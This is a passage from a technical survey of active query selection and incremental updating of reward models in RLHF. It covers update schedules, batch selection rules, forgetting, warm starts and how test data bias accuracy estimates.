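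With 4,096 features, however, the formula allows about 19,000 updates in 100,000 answers, or one every five answers. The determinant can double through small increases in thousands of directions, even if no single direction has gained much. A less sensitive test updates when the largest eigenvalue in step 1 exceeds 2. It gives the same √2 guarantee and never triggers earlier than the determinant test from the same starting point. With evenly spread queries, it would need only 13 updates for 10 features and 4 for 4,096. The advantage disappears if each batch concentrates on a single direction.

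### When the information depends on the estimate

For comparisons, the Fisher information should replace V, but it depends on the unknown weights through p(1 − p). If the estimated reward difference is off by ε, then p(1 − p) is off by a factor of at most e^ε. With an error of 0.5, the calculated information from a query is off by a factor of at most 1.65, but with an error of 3 it can be off by a factor of about 20. The determinant is therefore not very informative until the estimate is roughly right.

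Sawarni, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Linear Bandits with Limited Adaptivity*, deal with this by adding a test. If any available option's uncertainty exceeds a threshold that depends on the curvature constant κ, the algorithm tries the most uncertain option and refits a rough estimate to the data from such rounds. Otherwise it uses the rough estimate to approximate the information matrix, and refits its main estimate when the determinant of that matrix has doubled. Regret is of order √T, and its leading term does not depend on κ.

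But the bound on the number of updates does depend on κ, since it is of order κd² log² T. With κ = 150, d = 10 and T = 100,000, this is about two million, ignoring constants. That is more than the number of rounds, so the theorem does not rule out an update in every round. The simulations used a looser threshold and fitted the main estimate to all the data. On logistic problems with five features and 20,000 rounds, the method took between a fifth and just over a third as long as Faury and colleagues' method, which updates every round.

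*Achieving Limited Adaptivity for Multinomial Logistic Bandits* (Midigeshi, Goyal and Sinha, 2025) analyses regret differently and can drop the extra test, which reduces the dependence on T from log² T to log T. Its model also allows more than two possible answers. *Contextual Slate GLM Bandits with Limited Adaptivity* (Goyal, Midigeshi and Sinha) extends the approach to choosing a set of items that receives one joint reward.

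### A handful of fixed batches

Some teams must fix the update times in advance, for example because they book annotators for particular weeks. They need few updates if the options in every round come from the same distribution. For a total of T queries, *Linear Bandits with Limited Adaptivity and Learning Distributional Optimal Design* (2020) places the updates after T^(1/2), T^(3/4), T^(7/8) queries and so on. If T = 100,000, the first three updates come after 316, 5,623 and 23,714 queries.

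The spacing gives successive batches about the same total shortfall. After n answers, the typical shortfall per round is about 1/√n, ignoring the number of features. The total is therefore about 5,623/√316 for the second batch and 23,714/√5,623 for the third. Both are about 316, which is √T. The number of batches needed grows only like log log T, and Midigeshi and colleagues cite a proof that the best worst-case regret can't be achieved if the number grows more slowly.

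When the number of batches M is fixed and smaller, the regret bound of Sawarni and colleagues grows like T to the power 2^(M−1)/(2^M − 2), where M includes a warm-up batch. The last column leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Batches, including warm-up | Power of T | Bound relative to √T, for T = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.667 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 0.571 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 0.533 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0.516 | 1.2 |

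Most of the loss is gone by the fifth batch. The table shows the shape of the trade-off, but the constants are too large for it to be useful in planning a project. With ten features and weights of length at most one, the formula for the warm-up batch gives more than 40 million queries, even when T is 100,000.

Regret matters less for a team that only compares stored responses, and Chaudhuri and colleagues' two-stage procedure needs only one update. Large batches also allow a separate confidence interval for each batch.

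Many algorithms with few batches fix their selection rule at the start of each batch, so they must plan all their exploration in advance. Yu and Oh (2026), in *Practical and Optimal Algorithm for Linear Contextual Bandits with Rare Parameter Updates*, point out that this is unnecessary. Even when the answers are delayed, the queries are already known, so the algorithm can update its measure of uncertainty after each one. Their method refits only about log log T times, has regret of the best possible order up to logarithmic factors, and avoids the computationally intensive planning step. They also give a version for generalized linear models.

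### Asking only when the answer is uncertain

Under the schedules so far, the algorithm gets an answer in every round. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) reduces the number of answers as well as the number of updates. For each prompt, its algorithm draws one response at random and picks a second whose reward could plausibly exceed the first's by the most. It asks the annotator to compare them only if √(zᵀV⁻¹z) is above a threshold Γ. Otherwise it leaves the estimate unchanged and goes to the next prompt.

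The number of queries N then has a limit that doesn't depend on the number of prompts. Each query contributes at least Γ² to the running sum of zᵀV⁻¹z, where V is the matrix just before the query and Γ is at most 1. With every term capped at 1, that sum can't exceed 2d log(1 + N/(dλ)) for feature differences of length at most one, so

NΓ² ≤ 2d log( 1 + N/(dλ) )

For d = 10, λ = 1 and Γ = 0.1, the algorithm makes at most about 14,600 queries, whether it receives a hundred thousand prompts or a hundred million.

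The algorithm loses no reward on the prompts it skips if Γ is small enough. Let Δ be the smallest nonzero difference in reward between the best response to a prompt and any other response. Ji and colleagues set Γ so that the shortfall in reward on a skipped prompt is below Δ, so it must be zero. The algorithm then needs on the order of d²/Δ² queries, with a further factor of κ². Setting Γ this way requires a value for Δ, and they suggest a grid search to find one. A single response that is almost as good as the best one for its prompt can make Δ tiny.

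They also tested a practical version that the theory doesn't cover. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The algorithm requests an answer when the model's implied reward difference is small, and otherwise trains on the answer the model predicts. (The printed formula reverses this inequality, but the description and the reported query counts agree with the rule given here.) The score is the average over six tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness.

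| Training of a seven-billion-parameter model | Answers used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| DPO, all comparisons | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| Selected queries, predicted answers for the rest | 32,000 | 59.01 |
| Selected queries only | 38,000 to 43,000 | 58.44 to 58.50 |

The selective method beat full DPO with about half the answers, but the selection doesn't seem to be the reason. Without the predicted answers, it did slightly worse than ordinary DPO stopped at 35,700. The overall gain also comes entirely from TruthfulQA, and the average over the other five tests was 0.3 points lower than with full DPO.

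Unlike the theoretical rule, the practical rule is a form of uncertainty sampling. If a model is confident but wrong about clarity, the rule would never select questions about clarity for labeling, and the model would train on its own mistaken predictions. This would worsen the lock-in described earlier.

### Near-duplicates in a batch

Suppose past comparisons have given an information matrix of [1, 0; 0, 1] for accuracy and clarity, and both estimated weights are zero, so that p(1 − p) is 0.25 for every query. An algorithm has to choose two of three candidates, with feature differences (4, 0), (3.9, 0.2) and (0, 3). Added alone, the first would raise the determinant from 1 to 5, the second to 4.81 and the third to 3.25. Ranking the candidates by these individual increases therefore selects the first two, which are nearly the same query.

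| Batch | Determinant | Standard error, accuracy | Standard error, clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) and (3.9, 0.2) | 8.85 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| (4, 0) and (0, 3) | 16.25 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The near-duplicates leave the clarity weight as uncertain as before. Maximising the determinant over the whole batch selects the second row, whose determinant is nearly twice as large.

Checking every batch is impossible with thousands of candidates, but a greedy method works well. The algorithm picks the best single query, adds its information to the matrix, and rescores the rest. After (4, 0), the query (3.9, 0.2) would multiply the determinant by only 1.77, while (0, 3) would multiply it by 3.25. The algorithm needs no answers to do this, because the expected information depends only on the query and the current estimate. The logarithm of the determinant has diminishing returns, so the greedy method always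 achieves at least 63% of the largest possible increase in the logarithm.

Shen and colleagues define their D-optimal rule by the determinant of the whole batch but use a faster approximation to maximise it. They start from the total information M of all candidates in the pool and calculate how much the determinant would fall if each candidate's weight were reduced slightly. This amounts to scoring each query by

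p̂(1 − p̂) zᵀM⁻¹z

and taking the highest scores. In the example, it selects (0, 3) and then (4, 0), as it should, because the two accuracy queries share the credit for their direction.

The approximation can still select duplicates. Suppose the pool holds three copies of an accuracy query and two of a clarity query. Each accuracy query scores 1/3 and each clarity query 1/2, so a batch of two contains both clarity queries and no accuracy query. The score favours directions that are rare in the pool, but it doesn't change once the batch covers them. Greedy selection that rescores the remaining queries after each pick would avoid this, but it would take more computation.

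### Eight selection rules compared

Shen and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons on language-model data. They tested eight rules.

| Rule | Queries it favours |
|---|---|
| Random | none in particular |
| Entropy | predicted answers closest to 50% |
| Maximum difference | largest predicted reward difference |
| Design matrix | large determinant of the batch's V, ignoring predictions |
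| Coreset | a small set whose fit resembles a fit to the whole pool |
| BatchBALD | answers that jointly tell most about the parameters |
| D-optimal | large determinant of the batch's Fisher information |
| Past-aware D-optimal | the same, with the information from earlier batches added |

The experiments used prompts from two public datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, and responses from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama-3-8B. The reward model was a small neural network on top of fixed embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a prompt and response. After each batch, the whole network was retrained on all the answers so far, and the feature-based rules were applied to its last layer. The evaluation measured how well the trained network ranked 500 responses to each test prompt, and how good its top choice was according to the reward model that had supplied the answers.

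The two D-optimal rules did best across models and datasets. The other rules were less stable during training and varied more between the five random seeds. Doubling the prompt pool or the width of the network made little difference.

The two D-optimal rules performed better with smaller batches, down to 125 answers, while the other rules showed no clear trend. Since retraining on 10,000 answers took only a few minutes, Shen and colleagues recommend small batches with frequent retraining. This is sensible advice for a small network, but the experiment doesn't establish that fresher estimates caused the improvement. Each round offered a new pool of 20,000 candidate pairs, so collecting 10,000 answers in batches of 125 means choosing from 1.6 million candidates, compared with 200,000 for batches of 1,000. The smaller batches may have done better only because the algorithm was eight times as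 selective. A fair test would keep the total number of candidates the same.

They also let the algorithm compare responses to different prompts. In most cases this made every rule more efficient, and it helped the entropy rule most. One likely reason is that two responses to the same prompt with nearly equal rewards often have similar features, so comparing them provides little information. Responses to different prompts can have equal rewards but very different features.

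Comparisons between responses to different prompts only make sense if rewards are on a common scale across prompts. A person may find it hard to say whether a good recipe is better than a good proof. The experiment replaced the annotator with a reward model, which scores every response on one scale. It therefore shows how much cross-prompt comparisons could help if people answered them consistently, which they may not.

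### Spending answers on the difficult pairs

Zhao and Jun turn their goal of ranking every pair correctly into a design criterion. Their ideal mix of queries minimises the largest value of

zᵀH⁻¹z / (z·θ₀)²

over all pairs, where H is the average information per query. A pair with a reward difference half as large therefore needs an estimate with half the standard error.

An example with one feature per query shows the potential saving. Suppose d − 1 of the weights are 1 and the last is a small number ε. Determining the sign of the last weight takes on the order of 1/ε² answers. A rule that equalises uncertainty gives every feature about that many, for a total of d/ε². An algorithm that drops each feature once its sign is clear needs only about d + 1/ε². For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, the totals are 10,000 and 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

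As the true weights are unknown, the algorithm works in rounds. In each round, it estimates the weights, computes a mix of queries for the undecided pairs, and removes any pair whose estimated reward difference is clearly nonzero. For bounded reward differences, Zhao and Jun prove a bound on the total number of answers whose leading term is within constant and logarithmic factors of the minimum. At the end, the algorithm repeats all the selected queries and fits the reward model only to the new answers, which doubles the number of answers needed. The repetition is necessary because their confidence interval is valid only for fixed queries. They say the bound of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues has the same limitation, but that bound was designed for adaptively chosen queries, so a wider interval could make the repetition unnecessary.

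Their simpler greedy rule has no such final step. It picks the pair with the largest value of

half-width of the confidence interval − |estimated reward difference|

At first the intervals are wide, so the rule explores much as D-optimality does. Later the estimated differences matter more, and the rule concentrates on pairs with small estimated differences. An algorithm could also use this rule to avoid repetition in a batch, by recomputing the interval widths after each pick and keeping the estimated differences fixed until the answers arrive.

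Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on human preference labels from the same two-part dataset that Shen and colleagues used, with fixed features and batches of 50. Averaged over 50 runs, it predicted held-out preferences more accurately than all five alternatives. D-optimality did well early but stalled, while uncertainty sampling, which is equivalent to the entropy rule, started slowly and nearly caught up with the greedy rule. Zhao and Jun attribute the stall to D-optimality ignoring the answers, although the version they describe does use them to estimate p(1 − p). A simpler explanation is that D-optimality kept querying pairs whose order was already clear.

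The advantage was smaller when the reward models were used to pick the best of eight responses, as judged by two larger reward models. The greedy rule was ahead on average, but its lead over D-optimality was modest, and some of the confidence intervals in these comparisons included zero.

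## What changes when the reward model is a neural network?

Most developers train the entire reward model, including the language model that computes its features. The selection rule still drops out of the likelihood, because that argument works for any formula for the probability of an answer. But most guarantees about the estimate require fixed features, and they fail or become uninformative when training changes the features, so developers have to rely largely on experiments to decide how to update the model.

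### Four assumptions that fail

A network with two weights is enough to show the difficulties. Let the reward difference in a query be uwz, where z is an input difference, u a weight in an early layer and w the weight in the last layer. The product uz acts as the feature difference. If u is fixed, fitting w is logistic regression. If training also changes u, four assumptions of the linear theory fail.

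- **The features stay the same.** Suppose 100 past queries have z = 1, u is 1, and w is near zero. The stored information about w is then 25. If later training doubles u, the same queries carry an information of 100, but an incremental update that has deleted them would still use 25.
- **The likelihood has one maximum.** The weights (1, 2), (2, 1) and (−1, −2) give identical predictions, so no amount of data can tell them apart. Larger networks can also have several local maxima whose predictions differ.
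- **Training reaches the maximum.** The convergence proof for linear models begins with a score of zero at the estimate. Developers often stop after one or a few passes over the data, when the score isn't zero.
- **The starting point doesn't matter.** If u and w both start at zero, the gradient is zero and training never moves. From other starting points, a large network can fit the same answers equally well and still rank new responses differently.

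Convergence to the true weights is therefore no longer a sensible goal, but one can still ask whether the predicted reward differences converge to the true ones.

### Training only the last layer

If a team freezes everything except the last layer, the reward model is linear again and the earlier results apply. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, uses this case to justify choosing queries by Fisher information. If the queries are chosen adaptively, they must still meet the growth and stability conditions.

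The frozen features may come from earlier comparisons. Suppose a team trains the whole network on 5,000 comparisons, freezes all but the last layer, and collects 20,000 more. Given the first 5,000 answers, the features are known, so each later answer still adds a term with mean zero to the score at the true weights. This argument for the guarantee doesn't apply to the first 5,000 answers, because training adjusted the features to fit them.

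Freezing also makes misspecification more likely, because the last layer can't learn to reward a quality that the frozen features omit.

A team can also use one model to choose the queries and train another for use. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) select pairs with an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model, and they update the ensemble on new and earlier answers together. They then train a separate eight-billion-parameter reward model on the finished dataset. Because this is an ordinary fit to all the data, the shortcuts taken during collection affect the final model only through the choice of pairs.

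Reward models trained on randomly chosen pairs scored 0.568 on the benchmark RewardBench 2. Choosing the pair with the greatest uncertainty raised the score to 0.587, and choosing the pair with the largest plausible reward difference raised it to 0.629. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 as noise, so the uncertainty rule did not clearly beat random choice. Two bandit rules designed to find the best responses did worse than random choice, scoring 0.514 and 0.520. A language model supplied all the labels.

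### Gradients in place of features

Near its current weights, a network behaves almost like a linear model. If the weights change slightly, the reward difference in a query changes by about g·(change in weights), where g is the gradient of that difference with respect to all the weights. The gradient therefore replaces the feature difference z. In the two-weight network, g is (wz, uz).

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use this idea to bound the error of a nonlinear reward model. They measure the error with the average of ggᵀ over the comparisons, which for a linear model is V/n. Call the size of the error x. For large n and without regularisation, their main inequality has roughly the form

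x/κ ≤ √(d/n) + A x²

where d is the number of weights, κ is the curvature constant, and A measures how quickly the gradients change as the weights change. For a linear model A is zero, and the inequality gives the familiar bound κ√(d/n).

If A is positive, the inequality allows x to be either small, close to κ√(d/n), or larger than about 1/(κA). The theorem excludes the second range by requiring all permitted weights to lie in a sufficiently small region. The error then goes to zero as answers accumulate, whereas the earlier nonlinear bound by Zhu and colleagues levels off at a positive constant. A second theorem evaluates the gradients at the estimated weights instead of the unknown true ones, so a team can calculate the matrix.

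The theorem requires the smallest eigenvalue of this matrix to be positive, and large networks don't meet that condition. In the two-weight network, every gradient is a multiple of (w, u), so the smallest eigenvalue is zero for any dataset. It is also zero for a reward model with nine billion weights and 200,000 comparisons, because each comparison supplies information about at most one direction. The permitted region also shrinks in proportion to 1/d if the other constants stay the same. This matters somewhat less for fine-tuning, where the weights may stay close to their pretrained values, but the region is still very small when d is in the billions.

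Guoxi Chen and colleagues also propose an active algorithm. It chooses the batch that most increases the smallest eigenvalue, then refits to all the data while keeping that eigenvalue above half its previous value. The theorems assume independent comparisons, so they don't cover this algorithm.

In a test on a simulated running robot, a reward model with 84 weights predicted 73.4% of preferences correctly after 100 comparisons. Adding 50 random comparisons raised this to 77.4%, while adding 50 chosen by the active algorithm raised it to 96.4%. The active version also used the constrained fit, so the selected comparisons may not account for all of the improvement. The model also had fewer weights than comparisons, unlike any reward model built on a large language model.

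*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses the gradients of a full language model, which itself supplies the rewards through DPO. It queries the pair with the largest √(gᵀV⁻¹g), where V is now the sum of ggᵀ over past queries. Its error bound is for fully connected networks with very wide layers, where training barely changes the gradients, so the linear approximation stays accurate.

A language model has too many weights for this matrix, so Lin and colleagues compute gradients only for a small set of added weights, about 1–2% of the model's size, and compress the gradients by random projection. They also rescale each gradient to length one, because longer responses have smaller gradients and the rule would otherwise favour short ones. After each selection they add the new gradient to V, which discourages near-duplicates within a batch. They tested the method on two models, with two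 and seven billion parameters, using a reward model trained on human preferences in place of annotators. It outperformed random selection, the linear method of Das and colleagues, and a heuristic.

The algorithm departs from the theory by training the language model only on the newest batch, starting from the previous weights, while V includes the information from every past batch. If the model loses what it learned from an old batch, the directions that batch covered still count as well explored in V, so the rule is unlikely to select data in those directions again.

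### A filter in 200 directions

Another approach is to let training change the network only in a few directions, and to keep a complete record of the uncertainty in those. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Bıyık do this with a method called PreferenceEKF:

1. Train the network by gradient descent on a few labelled comparisons, recording the weights along the way.
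2. Find the 200 directions in which the weights varied most. (Random directions also work.)
3. From then on, allow changes only in those directions.
4. After each new answer, update the estimate and a 200 × 200 covariance matrix with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements.

The filter step closely resembles the Newton step for linear models, with the covariance matrix replacing the inverse information matrix. It also adds a small amount to the covariance before each update, so old answers gradually lose influence. It assumes a noise variance of 0.07 for every answer, although a choice between two equally likely answers has a variance of 0.25.

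Zhou and Bıyık tested PreferenceEKF on 12 simulated control tasks, with eight initial comparisons and 60 further queries. The reward models had two hidden layers of 64 units. PreferenceEKF learned from each new answer once, while the four alternatives retrained on all the answers so far. With active selection, PreferenceEKF took 12 minutes, about a fifth as long as an ensemble of five networks. A method that samples possible values of the last layer's weights took 780 minutes.

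That last-layer method predicted preferences almost as well as PreferenceEKF, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.064). PreferenceEKF was clearly better than the ensemble. The three alternatives that relied on gradient descent failed to fit the preferences when Zhou and Bıyık cut their computation to match PreferenceEKF's, so they needed their longer training.

Active selection contributed little to these results. For PreferenceEKF, it was not significantly better than random selection (p = 0.077), though it clearly helped the ensemble. When the labels came from many human annotators instead of a simulator, no method predicted them well, and active selection didn't help any of the methods.

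The method works in small networks, but Zhou and Bıyık say it is unclear whether it will work for reward models the size of foundation models. Sixty answers can determine at most about 60 of the 200 directions, so the initial assumptions largely determine the rest. If rewarding clarity requires a change outside the chosen directions, the filter cannot learn that change, however many answers it receives.

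### Forgetting

In a network, unlike a linear model, accuracy and clarity can share weights, so training on comparisons of one can alter the reward for the other. Suppose the reward is

r = u(w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × clarity)

and all three weights are 1. The effective weights on accuracy and clarity are then both 1, while the true ones are 2 and 1. Training in small gradient steps on accuracy pairs alone raises u and w₁ together until their product is 2, so both end at 1.41. The effective clarity weight, uw₂, has also risen to 1.41, although it was correct before and nobody answered a question about clarity.

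In machine learning, "forgetting" means losing earlier learning during later training, and researchers call it "catastrophic" when the loss is nearly complete. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) measured forgetting in language models trained by DPO, first on one kind of preference and then on another. After training on harmless responses, a model's average reward margin for them was 0.925. Further training on helpful responses reduced that margin by 24%, to 0.707, while accuracy on helpfulness rose from 38.1% to 57.8%. Whichever preference came first, the model still did better than chance on it after the second round of training, so forgetting was only partial.

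The usual remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into each new batch. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained a transformer with two million parameters on four tasks in turn: addition, reversing digits, sorting and modular addition. Replay eliminated forgetting, even though the model generated the old examples itself and no data were stored. Penalising changes in the model's predictions on replayed examples worked slightly better than ordinary training on them. How much the model forgot also depended on its size, the size of the dataset and the learning rates.

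A reward model doesn't generate text, so it can't recreate its old training examples. A team could instead save old queries with the model's predictions and penalise changes in those predictions. This would also preserve the old model's mistakes, so the annotators' answers are a better choice if available.

Old comparisons can usually be kept. At five kilobytes per comparison, 200,000 comparisons take one gigabyte, while the weights of a nine-billion-parameter model take 18 gigabytes at two bytes each. Deleting old data therefore saves little memory when the network is large. The remaining reason not to reuse old comparisons is the computation it takes, which a team can limit by replaying a fixed number of them in each batch.

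Drawing the old comparisons uniformly from the history replays early ones more often, because they are available for longer. If a team replays one old answer for each new one until it has collected 100,000 answers, it replays the 1,000th about 4.6 times on average and the 50,000th about 0.7 times. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the same imbalance in reinforcement learning, where networks overfit to their earliest experience and learn less well afterwards. Selecting recent answers with higher probability would correct the imbalance.

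### Starting from the previous weights

A neural network's starting weights can affect the result even if a team trains on all the data. Starting each fit from the previous estimate is called a warm start. It doesn't change the result of logistic regression, but Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, found that it made neural networks less accurate on new examples.

They trained image classifiers on half of a dataset and then continued training them on all of it. For comparison, they trained other classifiers on all the data, starting from new random weights. The table shows the percentage of new images classified correctly by the classifiers trained with the Adam optimiser.

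| Model | CIFAR-10, new start | CIFAR-10, warm start | SVHN, new start | SVHN, warm start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer network | 78.0 | 74.4 | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| Three-layer network | 39.4 | 36.1 | 76.7 | 69.4 |
| Logistic regression | 33.8 | 33.3 | 22.4 | 22.2 |

The warm-started 18-layer network fitted its training data as well as the one trained from scratch, so checking the training loss would not have revealed its lower accuracy on held-out data. When images arrived in batches of 1,000, the accuracy gap between the two networks grew with each batch. A few passes over the first half of the data were enough to reduce the warm-started network's final accuracy. Some learning rates and batch sizes closed the gap, but training then took as long as it did from scratch, and the final weights had little correlation with the starting ones.

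One likely cause is an imbalance between old and new examples in the Bradley-Terry score. If the model already gives the preferred response in an old comparison a reward 5 points higher, that comparison contributes only 0.007 times the gradient of its reward difference. A new comparison with a predicted difference of zero contributes 0.5 times its gradient. This weight is about 75 times as large, so the new data dominate training at first.

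Ash and Adams reduce the imbalance with "shrink and perturb", which multiplies all the weights by a number below one and adds a little noise before each new round. If we shrink only the last layer of a reward model to 40%, every reward difference shrinks to 40% and the ranking stays the same. The old comparison's difference falls from 5 to 2, its multiplier rises to 0.12, and the new comparison now counts only about four times as much as the old one. In their image experiments, shrink and perturb closed most of the accuracy gap, and training was still faster than starting from scratch.

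These experiments are old, and the networks started from random weights. A reward model starts from a pretrained language model, so a "new start" normally means going back to the pretrained weights and adding a new last layer. Ash and Adams distinguish their result from the well-established benefits of pretraining. Their findings are a reason to test a warm-started reward model against a refitted one on new comparisons, but we can't predict from them how large the difference will be.

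### Losing the ability to learn

After very long training on changing data, a network may adapt more and more slowly to new examples, which researchers call loss of plasticity. The economics survey lists three mechanisms that can occur separately: units stop responding to any input, weights grow too large, and features become nearly redundant. *AltNet* (2025) describes the underlying cause as still unknown.

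Most remedies reset part of the network. Continual backpropagation gives new weights to units that contribute almost nothing. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) argues that resetting a unit completely can make training unstable, and instead resets each unit partially, by an amount that depends on its usefulness. In a simulated walking task with changing friction, partial resets kept the policy from collapsing over 400 million steps.

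In reinforcement learning, a full reset lowers performance because the untrained network may have to act immediately. This matters less for a reward model, because the old version can keep choosing queries while a new one trains on the stored comparisons. Periodically refitting from the pretrained weights is therefore a simple remedy for loss of plasticity, and it also removes any harm from warm starts.

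Loss of plasticity is probably not the main concern for reward models at present. The survey reports that standard networks can lose all plasticity after a few million gradient steps, but a single pass over 200,000 comparisons in batches of 64 takes only 3,125. A team that updates one model for years could reach millions of steps, but the evidence so far comes from control tasks and image classification, not reward models.

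### Combining data from several rounds

The most direct evidence on old preference data comes from Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They ran four rounds of collecting comparisons, training a reward model and training a policy against it. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, and a reward model with seven billion parameters stood in for the annotators. The trained reward models had 70 million parameters and the policy 410 million. They compared three datasets for training the reward model:

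- the latest round only
- all rounds so far
- a sample from all rounds, kept to the size of one round

Training on all rounds produced the best policies, as judged by the large reward model. By the fourth round, the full dataset was four times as large as the sample or the latest round, so its advantage came at least partly from the amount of data. Training on the sample worked slightly better than training on the latest round alone. Because those two datasets were the same size, this suggests that including older policies' responses helps a little.

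Wolf and colleagues also trained a separate reward model on each round and combined the models by averaging either their rewards or their weights. With 70 million parameters, neither method was clearly better than using the latest model alone. With 160 million, averaging the rewards came close to training on all the data by the fourth round, as did using the lowest reward given by any of the models. In a linear method, information matrices can determine how much each batch counts in each direction, but averaging network weights has no equivalent.

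Every reward model in this study started from the same pretrained weights, so the study doesn't test incremental updates or warm starts. It does show that discarding old answers has a downside, which is hard to justify here because refitting on everything over four rounds means processing ten rounds' worth of data instead of four.

### Incremental updates at nine billion parameters

The experiment by Asghari and colleagues from the opening section is the largest test of incremental reward-model updates in this literature. It trained a version of Gemma on 200,000 prompts, ranging from mathematics to creative writing, in batches of 64. The simulated annotator was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on human feedback. Success was measured as the average probability that this simulator would prefer the trained model's response to the initial model's,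 over 1,000 prompts not used in training.

The four methods differed in much more than how they updated the reward model.

| | Offline | Periodic | Online | Online, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of responses | initial policy | new policy every 400 batches | latest policy | latest policy |
| Reward model | one pass over all data | new pass over all data every 400 batches | one update per batch | one update per batch |
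| Pair sent to annotator | random | random | random two of sixteen | most disputed two of sixteen |
| Last part of reward model | linear | linear | linear | small network and ensemble |
| Policy training pairs | random | random | include highest and lowest reward | include highest and lowest reward |
| Positive nudge in policy training | no | no | yes | yes |

The periodic method reset both the reward model and the policy to their initial weights before each refit, then took one gradient step on the reward model for each batch collected so far. This refits the reward model to all the data but doesn't guarantee that it reaches the maximum of the likelihood. For 3,125 collected batches, the refits process 14,325 batches in total, 4.6 times as many as a single pass. Refitting after every batch would process about 4.9 million. Asghari and colleagues report that shorter periods between refits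 improve the results but require increasing amounts of computation, since each refit also requires training a new policy.

The online methods avoid this by updating the reward model and the policy after every batch. The reward model's update uses only the new comparisons, without replaying earlier ones. In the active version, training the main reward estimate updates the whole network, but the 100 additional estimates used to measure disagreement update only their own small networks on top of it. The method therefore does not account for uncertainty about the features.

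All three alternatives clearly outperformed the offline method. The active version did best and reduced the number of answers needed by a measured factor of more than ten. Forgetting and warm starts evidently did not cancel the benefits of frequent updates in this experiment, but they may have reduced those benefits. The experiment cannot show whether they did, because no version refitted the reward model and left everything else unchanged.

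Policy training also had a large effect. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with the nudge, a small positive number added to the signal that determines whether the policy makes a response more likely. Without it, they had to stop early or lower the learning rate, and both gave worse results. The online methods' advantage over the periodic one therefore can't be attributed to incremental reward updates. The comparison between the two online methods is much easier to interpret. They differ in how they choose pairs and in the last part of the reward model, and replacing the linear layer with a small network did not help the other methods.

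The paper's claim of a 1,000-fold gain is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

win rate = 1 − ½ (n/a)^(−b)

to the results of the offline and the active method, where n is the number of answers and a and b are fitted separately for each. The curves predict that the active method with one million answers would match the offline method with one billion. The training set has only 200,000 prompts, with one answer each, so this extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest amount of data in the experiment.

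Under this formula, the gain grows as a power of n that depends on the ratio of the two values of b. A rise from tenfold at 20,000 answers to 1,000-fold at one million implies a ratio of about 2.2. If the true ratio were 1.9, the gain at one million would be about 340-fold. The formula also assumes that both methods eventually approach a win rate of 100%, which an experiment with 200,000 answers can't establish.

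## Which test data measure the reward model fairly?

A fair test set represents the target distribution, which is the distribution of queries on which the reward model should be accurate. The queries that an active algorithm selects don't represent it, because the algorithm chose them for how informative they would be. A team that splits its collected data at random and tests on one part therefore measures accuracy on the algorithm's selection of queries instead of the target distribution.

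### Why a random split misleads

Suppose 80% of the pairs in the target distribution are easy, and the reward model agrees with the annotator on 95% of them. The other 20% are hard, and it agrees on 60% of those. Its accuracy on the target distribution is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%. Now suppose an active algorithm reverses the proportions, so that 80% of the pairs it selects are hard. A test set drawn at random from its data has the same mix, so the measured accuracy is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 60% = 67%.

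A random split of the collected data can also show the wrong trend. Suppose that in an earlier round half of the collected pairs were hard, and accuracy on the random split was 77.5%. Since then, the model's accuracy on hard pairs has risen from 60% to 65%, while the algorithm has raised their share of the collected data to 80%. Accuracy on the target distribution has risen from 88% to 89%, but accuracy on the random split has fallen to 71%.

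In *Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime*, Kottke, Schellinger and colleagues (2019) used a simple simulated classification task to test cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the labelled data and tests on the rest. Cross-validation strongly underestimated the true accuracy when the labels came from near the boundary between the classes, and tended to overestimate it when they came from far away. It probably also overestimates accuracy when the data come from a rule that compares the responses with the highest and lowest predicted reward, like the one in the Llama experiment of Li and colleagues.

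A random split also lets test answers influence training, because before the split the algorithm has already used every answer, including those that end up in the test set, to choose later queries. It is safer to set test pairs aside before collection starts and hide their answers from the selection rule.

### Answers that no model can predict

The 60% accuracy on hard pairs may reflect disagreement among annotators rather than errors by the reward model. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) states the usual assumption that one annotator's answer is a random draw from the population's preferences. Under this assumption, if 60% of people prefer response a, even a perfect reward model matches a single annotator only 60% of the time. More generally, if a share p of people prefer a, the highest possible accuracy on that pair is the larger of p and 1 − p.

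The model in the example could therefore already be perfect, if the caps are 88% on the target distribution and 67% on the selected data. But if 90% of people agree about each hard pair, the cap on the selected data is 91%, and a model with the same measured accuracy of 67% could still improve a lot.

A second, independent answer to each pair can tell these cases apart. Two annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 52% for a 60–40 split and 82% for a 90–10 split. For any mix of pairs with an average agreement rate A, the cap on accuracy lies between

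A and ½(1 + √(2A − 1))

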